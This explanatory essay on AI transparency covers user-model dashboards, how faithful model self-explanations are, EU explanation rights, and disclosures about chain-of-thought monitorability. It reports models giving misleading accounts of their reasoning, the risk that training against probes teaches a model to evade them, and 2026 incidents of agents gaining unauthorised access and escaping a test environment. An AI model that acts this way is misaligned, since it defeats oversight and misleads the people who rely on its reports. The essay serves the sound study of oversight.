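Software designers argued about a similar choice long before chatbots became popular. In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software directly or delegate tasks to it. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects and immediately see the effect, as when they drag a file into a folder. He wanted interfaces to be predictable and to leave users in control and responsible for the outcome. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act on their behalf. She argued that computers had become too complex, and users too untrained, for people to do everything themselves.

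Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than their debate suggests, because Maes also thought that agents needed a good visible interface. Modern chatbots are much closer to her agents, and they adapt to users without being asked. TalkTuner applies Shneiderman's principle of direct manipulation to such an agent. The user still delegates the work but can see one of the assumptions behind it and change it with a slider. However, direct manipulation depends on controls having predictable effects. Dragging a file moves only that file, while changing the model's estimate of a user's education may also change other things the model represents.

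### The costs of a display

Even an accurate warning light can be wrong most of the times it comes on. Suppose one answer in 100 is deceptive, and a light for deception comes on for 95% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 95 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones. About five out of six warnings will be false, and users may soon ignore them. Participants at a 2025 Harvard workshop that Weaver describes also worried that some probes of the user model reflect stereotypes more than insight. A gauge might read "female" because the user mentioned a dress, even if the model doesn't assume the user is a woman.

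A reading can also be offensive or intrusive. Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a coding assistant that estimates a programmer's skill. Some programmers would find the estimate reassuring and others insulting. They suggest asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. These criteria can conflict, since an unflattering estimate may explain why the assistant's advice is too simple. Letting users choose whether to see the estimate seems a reasonable compromise, though the model can still use it when it is hidden.

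Showing more readings makes each one easier to overlook. Karny and colleagues (2026) included only six traits for this reason, and users still found the changing display less clear than the fixed chart. Highlighting only the largest change helps, but a harmless change in formality could then hide a smaller rise in sycophancy.

Someone also has to decide what the panel shows and how. The researchers coloured empathy green, as desirable, and romance and sycophancy red, as potentially harmful. People who use a companion chatbot might disagree about romance. Colouring empathy green is also debatable, because Karny and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable. A company could also choose gauges that make its product look good.

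The conflict of interest is stronger when the user model has commercial value. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot, which may form an accurate estimate of how much a customer is willing to spend. The customer would like to see that estimate, but the dealer has a strong incentive to use it and hide it from the customer. If model providers send internal data to the businesses that use their models, as the 2023 essay proposes, the dealer will receive it first. Customers would then need a rule that gives them access too.

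A readout could also help people misuse a chatbot by showing them which messages bring it closer to a harmful state. Viégas and Wattenberg compare the readout to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast a car can go but makes driving safer overall.

They also ask whether a system could learn to fool the readout. A model could do this unintentionally. If developers reward it for a low reading on a deception gauge, training may make it less deceptive, or may change how it represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The reading improves in both cases. Training against a chain of thought carries the same risk.

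Displaying a gauge to users can create this pressure indirectly, because developers often train models on users' ratings, and people may give low ratings to answers that come with a red light. The model would then be trained against the gauge even if nobody had planned it. A user could also type the reading into the chat, which would give the model information it might otherwise lack. Viégas and Wattenberg half-seriously suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Developers would have a more dependable safeguard if they kept a second set of probes out of both training and the display, and regularly checked whether the displayed gauges still agreed with them.

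## How far should an explanation in words be trusted?

Most chatbots don't show users any measurements of their internal workings, so users usually have only the explanation in the chat. Suppose a chatbot recommends a loan and gives sensible reasons for it, without mentioning any improper influence, such as a commission for the company that runs it or a guess about the user's income. The user has to decide how strongly the lack of any mention suggests that there was no such influence.

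### What silence is worth

The answer depends on how often the model would have mentioned such an influence if there had been one. Imagine 1,000 recommendations, of which a hidden influence affected 100, or 10%. The model discloses the influence in a quarter of the cases where it is present and never reports one that is absent. It therefore discloses 25 influences and leaves out 75. The other 900 explanations are clean because there was nothing to disclose. The chance that a clean explanation hides an influence is

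75 / (75 + 900) = 7.7%

The user's initial estimate was 10%, so the clean explanation should barely change it. If the model disclosed nine out of ten influences, it would leave out only 10, and the chance would fall to 10 / (10 + 900), or about 1.1%.

These figures are illustrative. Both disclosure rates are close to ones researchers have measured with planted hints, but nobody knows how often hidden influences affect ordinary answers, and the results depend heavily on that rate. If half of the recommendations were affected, an explanation that mentioned no hidden influence would still leave a 43% chance of one with the first model and 9% with the second.

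The calculation also assumes that the model never reports an influence that was absent. If the first model did so in 5% of the unaffected cases, it would produce 45 false disclosures alongside its 25 true ones, so only 36% of its disclosures would be true.

A disclosure rate holds only for the kind of influence that researchers tested. Models often write out the steps when they decode a complicated hint, yet when a patient's sex affected Qwen3-8B's diagnosis, the model almost never used it in its written reasoning. A high disclosure rate on hints would therefore be weak evidence that the loan chatbot would mention a commission.

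### What the explanation is for

Some uses of an explanation don't require it to be faithful. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof, whether the model found it by reasoning, memory or luck. Users can also test a program or check a factual claim against its source. The user of the loan chatbot can look up the interest rate it quotes, but that doesn't reveal what the chatbot left out, such as a cheaper loan from another bank.

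Other users want to predict what the model will do next. A company that plans to use a chatbot for customer service needs to know how it will respond to the next thousand customers. An explanation can help with this even if it is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. This was false, but someone who believed it would correctly expect 95 and would probably predict the model's answers to similar sums.

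Someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did needs a faithful explanation. If a chatbot says it chose a loan for its low interest rate, the user can confirm that the rate is low, but not that it was the reason. Unlike a proof, a stated motive is a claim about the model's process that can't be checked from the text alone.

Assigning responsibility requires more than the model's explanation. If the loan turns out badly, a court may want to know who set up the commission, what instructions the model received and whether anyone at the company could have foreseen the result. The model's explanation is one piece of evidence, and contracts, logs and instructions may be more reliable.

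### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers can measure how much a model's explanations help predict its answers. They give a predictor, either a person or another model, a question and the model's answer. The predictor then guesses how the model will answer a slightly different question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the explanation improves the guesses, it contained useful information about the model.

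Positive results from 2025, such as Plunkett's, concerned preferences that held across many choices. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations of individual answers from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave, based on a short profile. For most tasks, the second question used another real profile that differed in no more than two features, such as age. Five other models made the predictions. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

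G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, G is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with G ranging from 11 to 37%. G averaged 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, so anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

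Results from other tasks don't support the idea that models mainly hide social bias. When models estimated people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the two profiles differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they weighed the relevant facts.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In every family, G was higher with the model's own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes still provided around nine tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, G was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of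 why any model might give that answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that students' reports about their own judgements closely matched the guesses of outsiders.

These results are averages from tasks in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so they are weak evidence about a model that does have a reason. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not be enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

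Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations helped both people and language models predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They might change a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. Participants were asked to predict the answer of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, rather than give the answer they themselves thought correct. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without explanations. The language models could also decide that the answer was impossible to infer, so part of their gain may come from a greater willingness to guess.

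Explanations that the model wrote after answering helped the language models with prediction about as much as chains of thought did. A text can therefore help with prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer, which is another reason not to treat predictive value as proof of faithfulness.

Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models also became much better at judging whether they would have answered differently without a planted hint, which the training had not covered. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. This limit matters because users can ask a yes-or-no question only about a factor they already suspect, while a good explanation could reveal one they had never considered.

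Karvonen and colleagues also cite a warning about tests that rely only on planted hints. In 2026, Hase and Potts found that one method gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

### Explanations and wrong answers

An explanation can help people predict a model and still make them more likely to accept its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations also increased reliance on language models' answers, both correct and incorrect. This fits the finding that longer explanations raise users' confidence without helping them spot errors.

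Kim's participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. A reader can check sources outside the chat. Contradictions are a useful warning, but they won't always appear, because a model can write a consistent argument for a wrong answer. It is therefore safer to use an explanation to find claims to check than to trust it because it is long or fluent.

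### How to test a stated reason

The most direct test is to change the suspected factor and ask again. Viégas could have asked for advice in two new conversations, giving a woman's name in one and a man's in the other. The conversations have to be separate because the model's first answer can influence its second. Each version also needs several runs, because a model's answers vary and a difference between two single answers may be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each prompt and counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points.

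The test works only if someone suspects the right factor, which can be hard to guess. In one of Karvonen's cases, a user asked for a lighthearted comedy and got a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt caused the change. When the researchers replaced it with "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. They found such causes with an automated investigator that ran 5 to 15 experiments on each surprising behaviour, for roughly one or two dollars. A company can easily afford that, but most users won't do that much work to check one answer.

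An edit may also change more than one thing. A different name, for example, can suggest a different age or ethnicity as well as a different gender. Some behaviour is so unstable that almost any edit affects it, as when small rewordings changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Conversely, removing a name may change nothing even though the model used it, if the mention of a dress also indicates that the user is a woman.

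Users can also compare a model's explanations with its actions. GPT-5.2's stated principle of not taking active measures failed this test when the men and women were swapped. Users of an agent that carries out tasks can check whether the files it mentions exist and whether it ran the tests it reports. But a match between words and actions is good evidence for a stated reason only if other likely reasons would have led to different actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one fits every sum it gets right, but other methods would give the same answers, so correct sums are not good evidence that it used that one.

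Evidence from inside the model can help when its words and actions are inconclusive. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of evidence about an AI system: its activations, its chain of thought, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. The experts interviewed for the paper disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm.

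Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they fail in different cases. In the loan example, 75 of the first model's 975 clean explanations left out an influence. Suppose a probe detects 60% of these influences and raises no false alarms. Then 930 recommendations pass both tests, and 30 of them (3.2%) have an undisclosed influence. If the probe detects only the influences that the model also discloses, the figure stays at 7.7%. Researchers therefore need to measure how well a probe works when the model's explanation omits the influence, not just its overall accuracy.

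Most users can't run this last test themselves and have to rely on the developer or on outside researchers.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

People who don't use an AI system can still be affected by it, for instance when a bank uses one to assess their application for a loan. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some of them a right to an explanation. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

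- An organisation has made a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system from the list in Annex III of the Act. The right does not cover systems in point 2 of that list, which concerns critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than on the company that developed the model. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Union or national law can make exceptions.

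A bank could describe the system's role from its own records, without needing the model to describe its reasoning. It might explain that the system gave the applicant a score, that an employee reviewed the score and that a low score normally leads to a refusal. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain if the score came from a language model. The bank could forward the model's own account, but that account might be clear and still omit the factor that mattered. The bank would have better grounds for its explanation if it had altered facts in the application and recorded how the score changed.

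The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, assumes that this exception refers mainly to the right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 is likely to matter most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system. Neither right would have helped Viégas find out why ChatGPT recommended a suit.

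It is also unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until that later date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems.

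### Accountability when an AI agent causes harm

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise these systems. It opens with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents acted without permission. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

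Investigators of such an incident need to find out whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, followed a bad one or knowingly exceeded its permission. Its actions may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, and different people may be at fault. Written reasoning helped investigators reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, so their work would have been harder with a model that wrote down less.

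However, accountability doesn't depend entirely on the agent's reasons. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without establishing exactly why it failed, and lawmakers could treat harm by AI agents similarly. This would settle who pays, but developers would still need to know the cause to prevent the next incident.

Investigators can also use a model's reasoning only if someone has kept it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must come next or what evidence developers must keep.

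### Should developers publish how informative the reasoning is?

The calculation in the loan example requires an estimate of how often the model discloses what influenced it. Developers are in the best position to measure this, because they can read the full chain of thought. As Constantin notes, the position paper that Pachocki co-authored in 2025 asked developers to report how well others could monitor their models' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of monitorability and, once standard tests exist, include the results in the documents they release with new models.

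Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make a more specific proposal. They chose five indicators from a list of 21:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The full chain of thought and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders only |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
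| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning matches the model's computation |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone |

They ask for several tests of faithfulness because each detects a different problem. Besides hint tests and changes to the written steps, they suggest rewording the text to check for a hidden code. If the model does worse when someone replaces its words with synonyms, the exact wording must have carried information that a reader would miss.

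Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported on all five indicators, but at least one had reported on each indicator, which suggests that full reporting is feasible. The companies use different tests and settings, so their results are hard to compare. Comparisons will remain difficult because Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game.

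Developers have reasons to resist the first indicator. They already cite competition and misuse when they hide the full reasoning from users, and Anthropic has warned that details of a model's architecture could easily leak. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have set a precedent by sharing raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms.

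They expect that publication will make a decline in monitorability damage a company's reputation, and that it will reassure each developer that its competitors are also making an effort. This pressure has limits. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and drew heavy criticism, but it released the model anyway. Outsiders learned from the disclosure to rely less on Astra's written reasoning, but the disclosure didn't make that reasoning more informative.

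Of the five indicators, faithfulness is the closest to the disclosure rate that the user of the loan chatbot needs. But a single published score would be an average over whatever influences the developer chose to test. The chatbot's owner may earn a commission, so to judge how far to trust an explanation that mentions no commercial influence, the user would need results for commercial influences in particular, measured on the same model with similar instructions.
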